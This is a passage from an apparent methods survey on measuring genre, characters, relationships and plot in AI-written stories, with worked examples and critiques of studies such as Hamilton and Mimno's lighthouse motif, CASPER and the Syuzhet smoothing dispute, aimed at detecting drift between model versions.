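Bamman, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *On Classification with Large Language Models in Cultural Analytics*, tested several classifiers on passages of about 500 words from older books in five genres: science fiction, detective stories, adventure stories, love stories and westerns. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. A simple classifier based on word counts was right 53% of the time, and a small language model fine-tuned on labelled passages was right 74% of the time. GPT-4o, given only a description of the task and ten examples, was right 71% of the time. Current models probably do better.

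Errors of this size tend to make drift look smaller than it is. Suppose a classifier is right 74% of the time for every genre and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other four. It labels 74% of detective stories as detective stories, and 6.5% of other stories. If the new version writes 10 percentage points more detective stories, the measured increase is 10 × (0.74 − 0.065), or about 7 points. If the classifier makes different mistakes on the two versions' stories, it can also show an increase where none exists.

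A fixed list of genres may also fit model-written stories poorly. A gentle tale about a lighthouse keeper belongs to none of the five genres, but a classifier without an "other" category must still assign it to one of them.

Categories the developer invents may need more work than familiar genres. In one test by Bamman and colleagues, classifiers had to recognise sentences that introduce strange new technology, a category literary researchers had recently devised. GPT-4o was right 56% of the time, about the same as always giving the more common answer. Three language models trained on about 600 labelled sentences reached 87% or 88%. "Accepts correction from someone in authority" is more like this category than like "western", so the developer should probably plan to label several hundred examples.

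Genre and topic are most useful for checking whether an apparent change in character is only a change in what the stories are about. In the earlier invented example, a fictional character accepts correction in 12% of the old version's stories and 9% of the new one's. Suppose these scenes occur only in stories about workshops, which make up 30% of the old version's stories and 22.5% of the new version's. If characters accept correction in 40% of each version's workshop stories, the overall rates are 12% and 9%. The overall rate then falls only because workshop stories make up a smaller share of the new version's output. A difference within the workshop stories would be more interesting, because this change in topic would not explain it.

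### Clustering by embeddings

Researchers can also group stories by their embeddings instead of their word counts. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. BERTopic, a popular tool, computes an embedding for each text, compresses it to fewer numbers, groups texts with similar embeddings into clusters, and finds the words that distinguish each cluster. As *A Comparative Evaluation of Structural Topic Models and BERTopic* (2026) explains, BERTopic usually assigns each text to a single cluster, whereas LDA gives it a mixture of topics. A story about a lighthouse keeper who defies the harbour master would then count as either a lighthouse story or a story of defiance. As with LDA, the developer should cluster the stories from both versions of the model together.

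Embeddings of whole stories can reflect style and setting as well as events. To reduce this effect when comparing models' stories with human ones, D K and Hatzel had GPT-5 break each story down into abstract themes, actions and outcomes, and computed embeddings of those. In a small test of 100 sets of three stories, the method agreed with human annotators 82% of the time about which of two stories was more similar to the third, while the annotators agreed with one another 86% of the time. When the reference story was by a person and the other two were by different models, the method agreed with the annotators half the time, no better than chance. The annotators also agreed with one another less often on these sets, 73% of the time.

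### Elias and the lighthouse

Hamilton and Mimno found the lighthouse keepers described earlier with a much simpler method, counting words. Hamilton had already studied how fiction narrowed across versions of GPT-3. The new study used a fairly small model from each of the four developers: GPT-5.4-Mini from OpenAI, Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from Google and OLMo 7B Thinking from the Allen Institute. Hamilton and Mimno report that larger models from the same families write similar stories.

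To find what the 20,000 stories had in common, Hamilton and Mimno had another model extract the settings, professions and characters' first names. They kept the 663 words that at least two of the four models used, then applied a statistical test for sudden drops in frequency to pick out a core of 11: the names "Elias", "Mara" and "Elara", the professions "keeper", "clockmaker", "baker", "fisherman", "librarian", "mayor" and "conductor", and one place, "lighthouse". At least one of these words appears in 88.3% of the stories, and adding the next 50 words raises that to 98%.

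Hamilton and Mimno then looked for a source. They compared the rates with 2,700 contemporary novels and with the data used to train OLMo 3, including fiction from the web and the stories in its post-training data. These are some of the rates per million words:

| Word | Generated stories | Published novels | Web fiction | Post-training stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
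| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

Amateur fiction doesn't explain the pattern either. Only 235 of 272,600 human stories from r/WritingPrompts mention a lighthouse, or 0.09%.

The post-training data is the most likely source of the names, even though under 4% of its stories contain a core word. The rate rises with each training stage, from 3.0% in the fine-tuning examples to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. (The counts for the three stages total 3,010, but the published total is 3,053.) About three quarters of all the stories derive from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations, and only 2.6% of those contain a core word. In one set of 1,650 stories, written to prompts with several constraints, 20.4% contain a core word.

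The evidence is not enough to conclude that the later stages taught OLMo 3 to write about Elias. Where the data contains a preferred and a rejected answer, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred one. Preference optimisation works on the difference between the two answers, so if the rejected stories mention Elias just as often, this training would do little to directly encourage the name. Counting the rejected stories would be an easy next step. A stronger test would be to retrain the model without the 3,053 stories and see whether it still writes about lighthouses.

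The count of training stories is also uncertain, because it comes from a classifier that separates fiction from other text. In a test on 400 samples, half of them fiction, the classifier found 98% of the fiction, but a quarter of what it marked as fiction was something else. If the same fraction was wrong in the post-training data, and the wrongly included texts had no core words, the real share of stories with a core word would be about 5% instead of 4%. That is still far too low for simple imitation to explain the 88.3%.

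### What word counts and topic models each miss

Hamilton and Mimno also fitted a 10-topic LDA model to the post-training stories. The main topics included fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons. The lighthouse stories did not form their own topic and were spread across the others, especially those with generic fiction. With only 10 topics for almost 79,000 stories, a motif that appears in fewer than 4% of them is unlikely to form its own topic. More topics might have separated it.

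The study did not fit an LDA topic model to the generated stories, where lighthouses are so common that the model might well have found them. Still, the result is a warning for anyone looking for drift, because if a replacement model began to write about a new motif in 3% of its stories, the average topic shares might barely change. A word-by-word comparison of the two versions could show the new motif immediately, so the developer should run both a topic model and a word comparison. Word counts can also miss drift, since a version could keep all its lighthouses and change what happens in them.

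Finding a motif also does not establish a trait. If models from four developers all write about lighthouses, we learn very little about the character of any one of them. The cause may be something the models share, such as similar training data or text written by one another. Hamilton and Mimno began by removing every word that only one of the models used, so no such word could appear on their list.

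The models differ even in how they use their shared vocabulary. Gemini used "Elias" 10,752 times per million words and Claude 9 times. Of the three names, "Mara" was the most common in GPT's stories and "Elara" in OLMo's. Claude rarely used any of them, but it mentioned lighthouses more than twice as often as any other model and titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". These habits could help identify which model wrote a story, but using "Mara" more often than "Elias" has no obvious connection to how a model treats its users.

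D K and Hatzel found some evidence that models differ in the stories they tell, not only in their vocabulary. Their annotators saw 18 sets of stories, each with a reference story and two candidates, one from the same model as the reference and one from a different model, all written to the same prompt. The annotators judged the same model's story to be closer in narrative 89% of the time.

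## Fictional characters and the relations between them

Topic models ignore word order, so the developer needs other software to work out which characters appear in each story and what they do.

### From text to fictional characters

BookNLP, a widely used program for analysing literary texts, finds names and groups those that belong to one person, so that "Tom", "Tom Sawyer" and "Mr. Sawyer" become one character. It links pronouns and descriptions to these characters (coreference resolution) and matches each line of dialogue to a speaker. UC Berkeley's *Multilingual BookNLP* explains that the program also predicts the subject and object of each verb, which shows who did what to whom.

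Take an invented passage: "Mara repaired the clock. The master scolded her, and the young apprentice refused to apologise." The software should recognise "Mara", "her" and "the young apprentice" as one person and collect three lists about her:

| What she does | What others do to her | What the text calls her |
|---|---|---|
| repair, refuse | scold | young, apprentice |

If the software mistakes "the young apprentice" for somebody new, the refusal disappears from Mara's list, and she seems to accept the scolding quietly.

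Such mistakes are common enough to matter. *Network Analysis, Plot Theory* (2025) reports that the French version of BookNLP found characters with a precision of 91.5% (the share of its finds that were right) and a recall of 85.2% (the share of real mentions it found). Its coreference resolution scored only 77.4 out of 100 on an average of three standard measures.

Software does better at matching dialogue to speakers. The software in *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (Michel, Attali and Epure, 2026) correctly identified the speaker of 94.5% of quotations across 22 English novels. Accuracy was 99.3% when the narrator named the speaker and 89.3% when the narrator gave no indication, as often happens in a quick exchange. But the software was given a correct list of characters, and the results cover only characters with at least 10 mentions, which many characters in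 short stories don't have.

The software's error rate could also differ between the two versions of the developer's model. If the old version usually writes "Mara said" and the new one "she said", the software has to resolve more pronouns in the new version's stories and will probably make more mistakes there. The developer should check a sample from each version by hand.

The next step is to turn the lists into scores. *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz, 2024) does this for 206,226 stories by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and 272,600 human stories from r/WritingPrompts. It takes the character with the most mentions as the protagonist, collects the verbs and adjectives attached to that character, and scores them with a dictionary that rates about 20,000 words from 0 to 1 on three scales: negative to positive, passive to active, and weak to powerful. On average,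 GPT-3.5's stories scored more positive and more powerful than the human ones, but less active.

It matters to the developer which list a word comes from, because "command" should raise the power score of the person who gives the command and lower that of the person who receives it. Huang and colleagues mention a dictionary by Sap and colleagues that rates verbs by how they divide power between subject and object.

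### Learned types and ready-made archetypes

The same three lists can reveal types of character. Bamman, O'Connor and Smith (2013), in *Learning Latent Personas of Film Characters*, introduced a method that learns the types, which they call personas, from the texts themselves. They used 42,306 film summaries from Wikipedia. Their method extends LDA, the topic model described earlier, by adding characters to the imaginary recipe:

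1. Each film has its own mix of personas, and each character in it gets one persona.
2. Each persona has three sets of probabilities over classes of similar words: one for what the character does, one for what others do to the character, and one for descriptions.
3. For each word about a character, draw a class from the appropriate set, then draw the word from that class.

In their toy example, a zombie mostly eats and kills, others kill it, and the text calls it dead.

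As with LDA, the software works backwards, inferring each character's persona from the words. If θₖ is the share of persona k in a film, and ψₖ(z | r) is the probability that the persona's words in role r come from class z, then the probability that a character has persona k is proportional to θₖ × ψₖ(z₁ | r₁) × ψₖ(z₂ | r₂), and so on for all the character's words. Suppose Mara performs one action from a "defy" class and suffers one from a "punish" class, and two personas are equally common. For the first persona, 40% of the actions it performs come from "defy" and 50% of those it suffers come from "punish". For the second persona, these are 5% and 20%. The products are 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, so Mara is 20 times as likely to have the first persona.

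Some of the results make intuitive sense. One version of the method gave Batman the same persona as Jason Bourne and Tony Stark, and put the Joker with Dracula. To test the personas more formally, Bamman and colleagues compared them with 72 character types, such as "the klutz" and "the corrupt corporate executive", from TV Tropes, a website where fans catalogue storytelling conventions. For each type, they found the persona that contained the most of its characters. In the best result, with 25 personas, these matches covered only 43.5% of the 501 characters, though that was about a third more than when they shuffled the personas at random.

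Ready-made archetypes, such as Carl Jung's trickster or the mentor in many adventure stories, come from a theory rather than from the texts. A classifier assigns each character to the archetype that fits best. Fixed archetypes make it easy to compare versions of a model, but they would miss a new kind of character that fits none of them. Learned personas could reveal such a character, provided the developer fits them to both versions' stories together. Somebody then has to interpret the personas, which carries the same risks as naming topics.

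Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, combine the two approaches. Their six archetypal scales, such as fool to hero and angel to demon, come from a statistical analysis of people's ratings of 2,000 fictional characters on 464 pairs of traits. The pairs include obedient or rebellious and leader or follower, both relevant to a model's disposition. However, the researchers asked 22 models to rate themselves and did not rate the characters in stories the models wrote. They conclude that the self-ratings are not neutral measurements of character, partly because models that describe themselves as obedient still fail to follow instructions when working as agents.

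### CASPER: how models portray their protagonists

A language model can also read a story and label its characters directly, with no need for separate lists of names and verbs. Brei, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER in the Machine*, used this approach to compare human and model-written protagonists. CASPER, short for Character's Portrayal Classifier, uses eight pairs of opposites adapted from the literary scholar Baruch Hochman:

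| Category | Opposite |
|---|---|
| Stylised: idealised, exaggerated or conventional | Natural: like an ordinary person |
| Coherent: actions, speech and inner life fit together | Incoherent: contradictory or unpredictable |
| Whole: enough detail for a complete personality | Fragmentary: large gaps remain |
| Literal: only an individual in the story | Symbolic: also stands for an idea |
| Complex: several traits or motives, perhaps in conflict | Simple: one or very few traits |
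| Transparent: thoughts and motives are clear | Opaque: thoughts and motives stay hidden |
| Dynamic: changes during the story | Static: stays the same |
| Closed: the ending settles the character's story | Open: important questions remain |

To check the labels, four trained students annotated 100 stories, half from r/WritingPrompts and half by GPT-4o-mini. Two people read each story, and a third settled any disagreement. Overall agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Brei and colleagues then tested prompts for the classifier, the open model Llama-70B, against the human labels. The table shows its macro F1 score, which averages performance on a category and its opposite. A classifier that always gave the same answer would score at most 50.

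| Category | Annotators' kappa | Classifier's macro F1 | Share according to annotators | Share according to classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stylised | 0.64 | 68 | 72% | 50% |
| Coherent | 0.46 | 63 | 97% | 96% |
| Whole | 0.52 | 57 | 78% | 88% |
| Literal | 0.55 | 61 | 34% | 59% |
| Complex | 0.61 | 62 | 87% | 84% |
| Transparent | 0.63 | 60 | 85% | 94% |
| Dynamic | 0.84 | 84 | 73% | 68% |
| Closed | 0.56 | 75 | 41% | 25% |

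For the main comparison, Brei and colleagues collected 200 recent human stories from another Reddit forum, r/shortstories, with 50 in each of four genres: domestic, romance, science fiction or fantasy, and suspense. Llama-70B wrote a prompt to match each story. Seven open models from the Llama, Phi and Mistral families each wrote three stories per prompt and GPT-4o-mini wrote one, which produced 4,400 model-written stories.

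Brei and colleagues first compared human and model-written protagonists by the more common label in each pair. By this measure, the two groups differ only in closure. Most of the models' protagonists have a settled ending, while most of the human writers' protagonists do not. By percentage, the models' protagonists are also more often stylised, dynamic and symbolic. Protagonists in both groups are overwhelmingly coherent, whole and transparent.

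The classifier's errors make the result on closure less certain. In the 100 test stories, it labeled only 25% of protagonists as closed, while the annotators labeled 41% as closed. If it missed as many in the main collection, closed protagonists might be the majority in the human stories too. Models could still write a larger share of them than people do, but the typical protagonist would be closed in both. The finding that both kinds of protagonist are usually literal is also doubtful, because the classifier greatly overestimated the number of literal characters in the test.

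Models with at least 14 billion parameters portrayed characters in much the same way as smaller ones, except that the smaller models wrote 10.2% more stylised characters. Model families also differed little. In every family, more than 80% of protagonists were whole and fewer than 64% were literal. Mistral's protagonists were more often stylised and less often coherent or closed than the others'. Brei and colleagues infer that Phi writes the most diverse characters and Llama the least, because the results varied most between the Phi models and least between the Llama models. But this doesn't measure the variety within a model's stories, since two models can differ even if each always writes the same kind of character.

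Genre had a clearer effect. Few protagonists in the models' domestic stories were stylised, though only 52% were literal. Romance protagonists were almost all coherent, whole and transparent. Science fiction and fantasy had the most stylised and symbolic protagonists, and 59% of them were closed. Suspense protagonists tended to be natural, and almost all were coherent and transparent. The human stories showed many of the same patterns. Therefore, as with the workshop stories, the developer should compare the two versions within each genre.

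Brei and colleagues also checked whether the same prompt produces the same kind of character each time. These are the percentages of prompts for which the label stayed the same "across all inference calls":

| Category pair | Prompts with a stable label |
|---|---|
| Complex or simple | 53.5% |
| Transparent or opaque | 45.5% |
| Dynamic or static | 35.5% |
| Stylised or natural | 30% |
| Whole or fragmentary | 27.5% |
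| Coherent or incoherent | 22% |
| Literal or symbolic | 13.5% |
| Closed or open | 3% |

The last figure is too low to describe three runs of a single model, because even labels assigned by coin toss would match across all three runs for about 25% of prompts. The figures are more likely the share of prompts for which all seven open models were consistent. If the models were equally consistent and independent of one another, 3% would correspond to about 61% for each model, and 53.5% to about 91%. Even on this reading, a single story per prompt is a poor guide to how a model ends its characters' stories.

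### Signed character networks

CASPER covers only protagonists, so it can't show how characters relate to one another. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (Nonaka and Perry, 2025) studied relationships between characters in more than 1,200 science fiction stories. About 1,000 came from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the rest from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly out-of-copyright books.

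The method turns each story into a network, with a point for each character and a tie between any two whose names appear in the same passage. Each passage is 1% of the story's sentences. A classifier scores the sentiment of every passage, and the software averages the scores of the passages that two characters share. The tie counts as +1 if the average is positive and −1 otherwise.

In an invented story, the master and Mara might share three passages. Two scenes of them working together score +2 and +1, and their quarrel over the clock scores −1.5. The average is +0.5, so the network shows a positive tie and no sign of the quarrel. The sign of a tie also reflects the mood of the passage, which may have little to do with the relationship, so two friends caught in a shipwreck could easily get a negative tie.

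Suppose this story has two more characters, a baker and a smuggler. The master, Mara and the baker all have positive ties with one another, and Mara has a negative tie with the smuggler. Three measures describe the network:

- **Density** is the share of possible ties that exist, 2m / (n(n − 1)) for m ties and n characters. Here it is (2 × 4) / (4 × 3) = 0.67.
- **Average tie** is the sum of the signs divided by the number of ties, or (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5.
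- **Clustering** is the share of a character's contacts who also have ties with each other, averaged over all the characters. The master's two contacts, Mara and the baker, have a tie, so the master scores 1, and so does the baker. Mara has three contacts, who form three pairs, and only the master and the baker have a tie, so she scores 1/3. The smuggler has only one contact and scores 0. The average is (1 + 1 + 1/3 + 0) / 4 = 0.58.

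Nonaka and Perry also measured clustering separately among positive and negative ties. Their averages were:

| Writer | Density | Average tie | Clustering, all ties | Clustering, positive ties | Clustering, negative ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
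| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Human writers | 0.18 | −0.06 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.40 |

An average tie of 0.66 means that about 83% of the ties in GPT-4o's stories are positive, compared with about 47% in the human writers' stories. The models tend to write close groups of friends with few enemies, while hostile ties are more likely to cluster in the human stories.

Some of the gap may come from the method. The software recognises names but not pronouns, and Nonaka and Perry noticed that the models repeat names more often, which creates extra ties. They argue that their conclusion about positive relationships still holds because it doesn't depend on overall density. This argument is more convincing for the average tie than for clustering, since extra ties could also make the positive groups look closer. The prompts may also matter, because they required 19 characters,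 the average for the human stories, and reminded the model of the full cast before each new chapter. The human stories are also mostly old, so part of the gap may reflect changing fashions in science fiction.

These problems are less serious for a developer who gives two versions of a model the same prompts. The method can distinguish between models. The average tie differs by 0.42 between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, about twice the standard deviation between stories by the same model. With roughly 250 stories from each, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. But nobody has shown that a model that writes friendlier characters treats its users any differently.

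### Which measures could reveal a disposition

Most of CASPER's categories, such as whether a character is whole, transparent or stylised, describe how the model tells a story and have no obvious connection to whether the model accepts correction. The same goes for network density and clustering. The share of positive ties is a borderline case, because training a model to be agreeable or training it on cheerful fiction might make its characters friendlier.

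Other measures are closer to the dispositions a developer cares about. None of the studies described here tested the connections in this table, so every row is a hypothesis:

| What to measure | How to score it | Disposition it might reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds power | Who gives orders and makes the final decision | Seeking control or deferring to others |
| Who obeys | How often characters comply after an order or correction | Accepting correction |
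| How AI characters treat humans | How often they help, deceive, protect or control them | Treatment of users |
| Whether wrongdoing is punished | What later happens to characters who lie, steal or cause harm | Tolerance of rule-breaking |

The AI Sydney fables would suit the third row, since many of their prompts ask for a metaphor about humans and AI. For the fourth row, the software would have to follow a character from the offence to the ending, so one coreference error could make a thief seem to escape punishment. The developer would also have to score other characters as well as the protagonist. A story in which a rebellious AI saves the city presents disobedience very differently from one in which the hero destroys the AI.

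The results for GPT-3.5 are a reason for caution about the first row. Its stories scored higher on power than human ones. If a model's protagonists simply resembled the model, one might have expected lower scores, because OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 to follow instructions.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) comes closer to linking fictional characters with a model's behaviour, but it studies how training stories affect the model. It reports that AI assistants absorb traits from the human characters in training stories who resemble them. In some of these stories, a helper starts talking like a pirate when the person asking for help becomes rude. These results don't show that the stories an assistant writes reveal its dispositions. A more direct test would be to train a model to accept correction more readily, without using any fiction, and see whether the apprentices in its stories do too.

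## Plot structure and emotional arcs

The developer needs a measure of plot, meaning the order of events and how one leads to another, to distinguish stories in which the same action leads to different events. For example, an apprentice who refuses a correction may apologise on the next page, or may open a rival workshop and prosper. A list of what each character does would include the refusal in both stories, but wouldn't show what it led to.

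### How to compute an emotional arc

The novelist Kurt Vonnegut thought that stories had simple shapes, which anyone could draw as a line moving between ill fortune and good fortune. Researchers approximate that line with an emotional arc, a series of scores for how positive the words are from the start of a story to its end. Computing and comparing arcs takes four steps:

1. Score each passage. The simplest way is to use a dictionary in which people have rated words for happiness. If the rated words in a passage are "friend" (8), "storm" (4) and "lost" (3), the passage scores 5.
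2. Smooth the series, so that it shows the broad movement and not every stray word.
3. Rescale the length, so that every story has the same number of points.
4. Group the arcs that have similar shapes.

Reagan, Mitchell and colleagues (2016), in *The emotional arcs of stories are dominated by six basic shapes*, did this for 1,327 books from Project Gutenberg. They slid a 10,000-word window through each book and averaged the word scores inside it, which completes the first three steps at once. For a book of N words and an arc of n points, the window moves forward (N − 10,001) / n words at a time. With 100 points, that is about 400 words for a 50,000-word book and 900 for a 100,000-word book.

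For the fourth step, they used three methods. One of them, singular value decomposition, treats every arc as a sum of standard curves called modes:

arc = w₁ × mode 1 + w₂ × mode 2 + w₃ × mode 3 + …

The software chooses the first mode to account for as much of the variation between books as possible, the second to account for as much as possible of what remains, and so on. Each book has its own weights, which can be negative, and a negative weight turns the mode upside down. The six shapes are the first three modes and their mirror images:

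| Mode | Positive weight | Negative weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rise ("rags to riches") | Fall ("tragedy") |
| 2 | Fall, rise ("man in a hole") | Rise, fall ("Icarus") |
| 3 | Rise, fall, rise ("Cinderella") | Fall, rise, fall ("Oedipus") |

The three methods only partly agree on these six shapes, although Reagan and colleagues present all three as supporting them. With clustering, they found four of the six among the eight most distinct groups, and with a neural network they found five. In a later thesis, *Towards a science of human stories*, Reagan (2017) reports the same six for a larger set of 4,803 stories. Even so, six looks more like a convenient cutoff than a count of the plots that exist.

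An emotional arc is also not a plot, as Reagan and colleagues stress. One of their best examples of the "Icarus" shape is *Battle-Pieces and Aspects of the War*, a book of poems. Their method also misses emotional moments that take up only a sentence or a paragraph, and they give Harry Potter's first kiss with Ginny as an example. A more serious problem for the developer is that "man in a hole" fits both a story where an apprentice takes a scolding, apologises and wins forgiveness, and one where the apprentice walks out after the scolding and does better alone.

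Story length is another obstacle. Reagan and colleagues treat 10,000 words as the minimum for a meaningful score, and they warn that dictionary methods usually do worse than chance on single sentences. The stories in Hamilton and Mimno's collection average 640 words. The developer could pool the first tenth of all 5,000 stories from one version, which gives about 320,000 words, and do the same for each later tenth. That would produce a stable average arc for each version, but if half the stories rose and half fell, the average would be flat. Asking a language model to rate each passage would give an arc for every story, but the developer would then have to check that model's ratings too.

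### How smoothing can create a shape

The second step caused a public argument in 2015. That February, according to Kim, the literary scholar Matthew Jockers released a version of Syuzhet, a program that scores every sentence of a novel and smooths the scores into a simple curve. Jockers had concluded that novels share "six, or possibly seven, archetypal plot shapes". Annie Swafford replied in *Problems with the Syuzhet Package* that the program did "not work as advertised". Some of Swafford's objections concerned the scoring, such as how the program handled negation, but the most damaging one concerned the smoothing.

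Syuzhet used a low-pass filter. Any series of scores equals its average plus a set of waves. The first wave completes one cycle between the start and end of the series, the second completes two, and so on. A low-pass filter keeps the slow waves and discards the fast ones. By default, Syuzhet kept only three components.

A small example shows what this can do. A story has ten passages, and its mood improves steadily from 1 to 10. The first smoothing setting replaces each score with the average of that score and its immediate neighbours. The second is a low-pass filter that keeps the average, the one-cycle wave and the two-cycle wave. Counting the passages from t = 0 to t = 9, the filtered score is

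5.5 − cos(36t°) − 3.08 sin(36t°) − cos(72t°) − 1.38 sin(72t°)

| Passage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Moving average | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Low-pass filter | 3.5 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 7.5 |

The moving average still rises from start to finish, but the filtered series falls, rises and falls again, turning a "rags to riches" story into an "Oedipus". This happens because every wave ends where it began. The curve has to return to its starting value just after the tenth passage, so it bends at both ends to bridge the drop from 10 back to 1. Schmidt (2015), in *Commodius vici of recirculation*, identified this problem using a similar straight line and found the same distortion in presidents' State of the Union addresses. Schmidt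 suspected that it explained why all six of Jockers's basic plots began and ended in roughly the same mood.

Swafford's own test exposed a different fault. She took James Joyce's *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man* and set every sentence to neutral except a few negative ones in the exact middle. Syuzhet drew a positive hump on each side of them, where the altered text had no emotion. The ten-passage filter does this too. If passages 5 and 6 score −5 and all the others score 0, it gives passages 2, 3, 8 and 9 a score of +0.6.

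Jockers admitted that the humps were false but thought the curve "not a bad approximation", because neutral passages are happy compared with a terrible middle. Keeping 100 components removed the humps but made the curves of real novels too complicated to read. Jockers found Schmidt's argument harder to answer. At Schmidt's suggestion, Jockers ran the filter on *Madame Bovary*, and the curve rose at the end, although the novel ends badly. He then gave up the filter for a while. A later version of Syuzhet added padding at the ends of the series, and the program now also offers a discrete cosine transform, which does not force the two ends of the curve to meet.

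During the dispute, Underwood (2015) objected in *why its hard for syuzhet to be right or wrong yet* that nobody could show the program to be right or wrong until it came with a specific argument. The developer does have a specific claim to test, that two versions differ, which makes the filter less dangerous. The filter gives versions with the same average scores the same curve, so it cannot create a difference, but it can put a real one in the wrong place. If the new version's stories were gloomier only in the middle, the filtered curves would also differ near the beginning and the end.

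Rescaling is riskier because a difference in length alone can make arcs look different. Jockers noted that cutting every book into the same number of parts gives longer books longer parts, whose scores tend towards neutral. If the new version's stories differed only in being longer, their arcs would look flatter.

### Plots as sequences of functions

The Russian folklorist Vladimir Propp analyzed about 100 folktales and identified 31 functions, which are events defined by their role in the plot rather than by who performs them. A mother telling her children not to open the door and a captain forbidding a sailor to go below deck are both examples of the function "interdiction". Propp held that functions occur in a fixed order, so an interdiction comes before its violation.

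Propp gave each function a symbol and wrote whole tales as formulas. In an example that Rettberg and Wigers reproduce, a tsar's three daughters go for a walk (β³) and stay too long in the garden (δ¹). A dragon kidnaps them (A¹). Three heroes answer a call for help (B¹C↑), fight the dragon (H¹–I¹), rescue the daughters (K⁴), return (↓) and receive a reward (w°).

Plot functions such as interdiction and violation could distinguish the two apprentices whose stories have similar emotional arcs. The developer could count how many interdictions lead to a violation and record what happens to the violator afterwards. This comes close to measuring whether a fictional character accepts correction, which the share of positive words does not.

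However, functions devised for Russian folktales don't suit every kind of fiction. In *Creative Convergence or Imitation?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) adapted them to Chinese web novels, using 100 popular books in five genres. Their list has 34 functions, 15 of them new or revised. Propp's donor, who gives the hero something magical, now covers the "golden finger", web readers' term for an extraordinary advantage. New functions include memory loss, a change in who holds power, and an explanation of how abilities work in the story's world.

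Two experts, a web novelist and a critic, could apply the scheme consistently, with a kappa of about 0.83. But the best two of seven language models, Qwen3 and Doubao, reached an accuracy of only 0.364 when given passages by two human authors that contained ten of the functions. Ma and colleagues conclude that models write formulaic plots because they don't understand narrative functions.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The test was very small, with only ten functions, and failing to match passages to unfamiliar labels doesn't show that a model can't plot a story, since many novelists would fail too. The result does matter for automatic counting, because a scorer this inaccurate would be little use for comparing two versions. A sensible next step would be to train a classifier on labelled examples, as Bamman and colleagues did for their new literary category.

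### One plot for 236 countries

Such a count may turn up little, judging by Rettberg and Wigers's 11,800 stories by GPT-4o-mini. In the typical American story, a woman comes home from a stressful job in the city. A childhood friend or an elderly neighbour tells her that people are leaving, or that a developer wants to demolish the old buildings. She organises a festival, the town recovers, and she stays. In the Norwegian stories, forest spirits warn a girl of a threat to the village, and she too usually organises the community. In one story for Ghana, smartphones have distracted young people from their traditions until a festival brings them back.

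Some Indian protagonists are exceptions and want to leave the village for an education, though many later return. Romance is almost absent everywhere, and the stories tone down real conflicts. In Propp's terms, they contain a lack and its removal, with very little villainy or struggle.

Rettberg and Wigers base their claim that one plot dominates across all 236 countries on word counts and close readings of stories from selected countries. They did not sort every story by plot, so they can't say exactly how many follow the pattern. They also studied only one small model. Their phrase "a preference for stability over change" describes the stories, though it could be mistaken for a trait of the model. Asking for a "Norwegian story" may itself lead the model to write about heritage and village life.

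D K and Hatzel tested for sameness more systematically, using software to make 53,240 of the three-story comparisons described earlier across ten models and human writers. When the reference story was by a model and one of the two candidates was by a person, the software chose the human story as the more similar one between 9.2% and 16.8% of the time, depending on the model. Even stories by different models usually resembled each other more than they resembled a person's.

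Surprisingly, a model's story was often judged closer to a human story than another human story was. GPT-5 compared a human-written reference story with two candidates, one by a human and one by a model, and chose the closer one. It chose the human candidate only 6.8% of the time against a story from one of four leading models, 21.6% against mid-sized open models, and 50% against small OLMo models. These percentages include only judgments in which GPT-5 expressed full confidence. Human annotators leaned the same way, but they saw just 11 such sets.

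D K and Hatzel attribute this to leading models converging on an average narrative, which can be closer to each human story than the human stories are to one another. For example, if four human stories sit at the corners of a square with sides of length 2, they are at least 2 apart, while a story at the centre is only about 1.4 from each. A second, compatible explanation is that models may stay close to the literal premise of a prompt, while people on Reddit take it in different directions.

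Asking models for variety did not help much. D K and Hatzel showed each model all the stories that the models in its group had written so far and told it to write a story as different from those as possible. The new stories were still much more like one another than like human stories.

This narrowness gives many dispositions little chance to appear, but it helps in detecting drift, because a change stands out when a model nearly always tells the same story.

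### StoryScope

A similarity score shows that two sets of stories differ, but not how. Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026), in *StoryScope*, scored hundreds of separate features instead. They began with 10,272 human short stories from Books3, a large collection of published books. Gemini 2.5 Flash turned each story into a writing prompt of at most 120 words, and five models were each given every prompt: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. After 24 refusals, the collection had 61,608 human and generated stories, averaging 4,753 words.

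The features came from a language model, in four steps:

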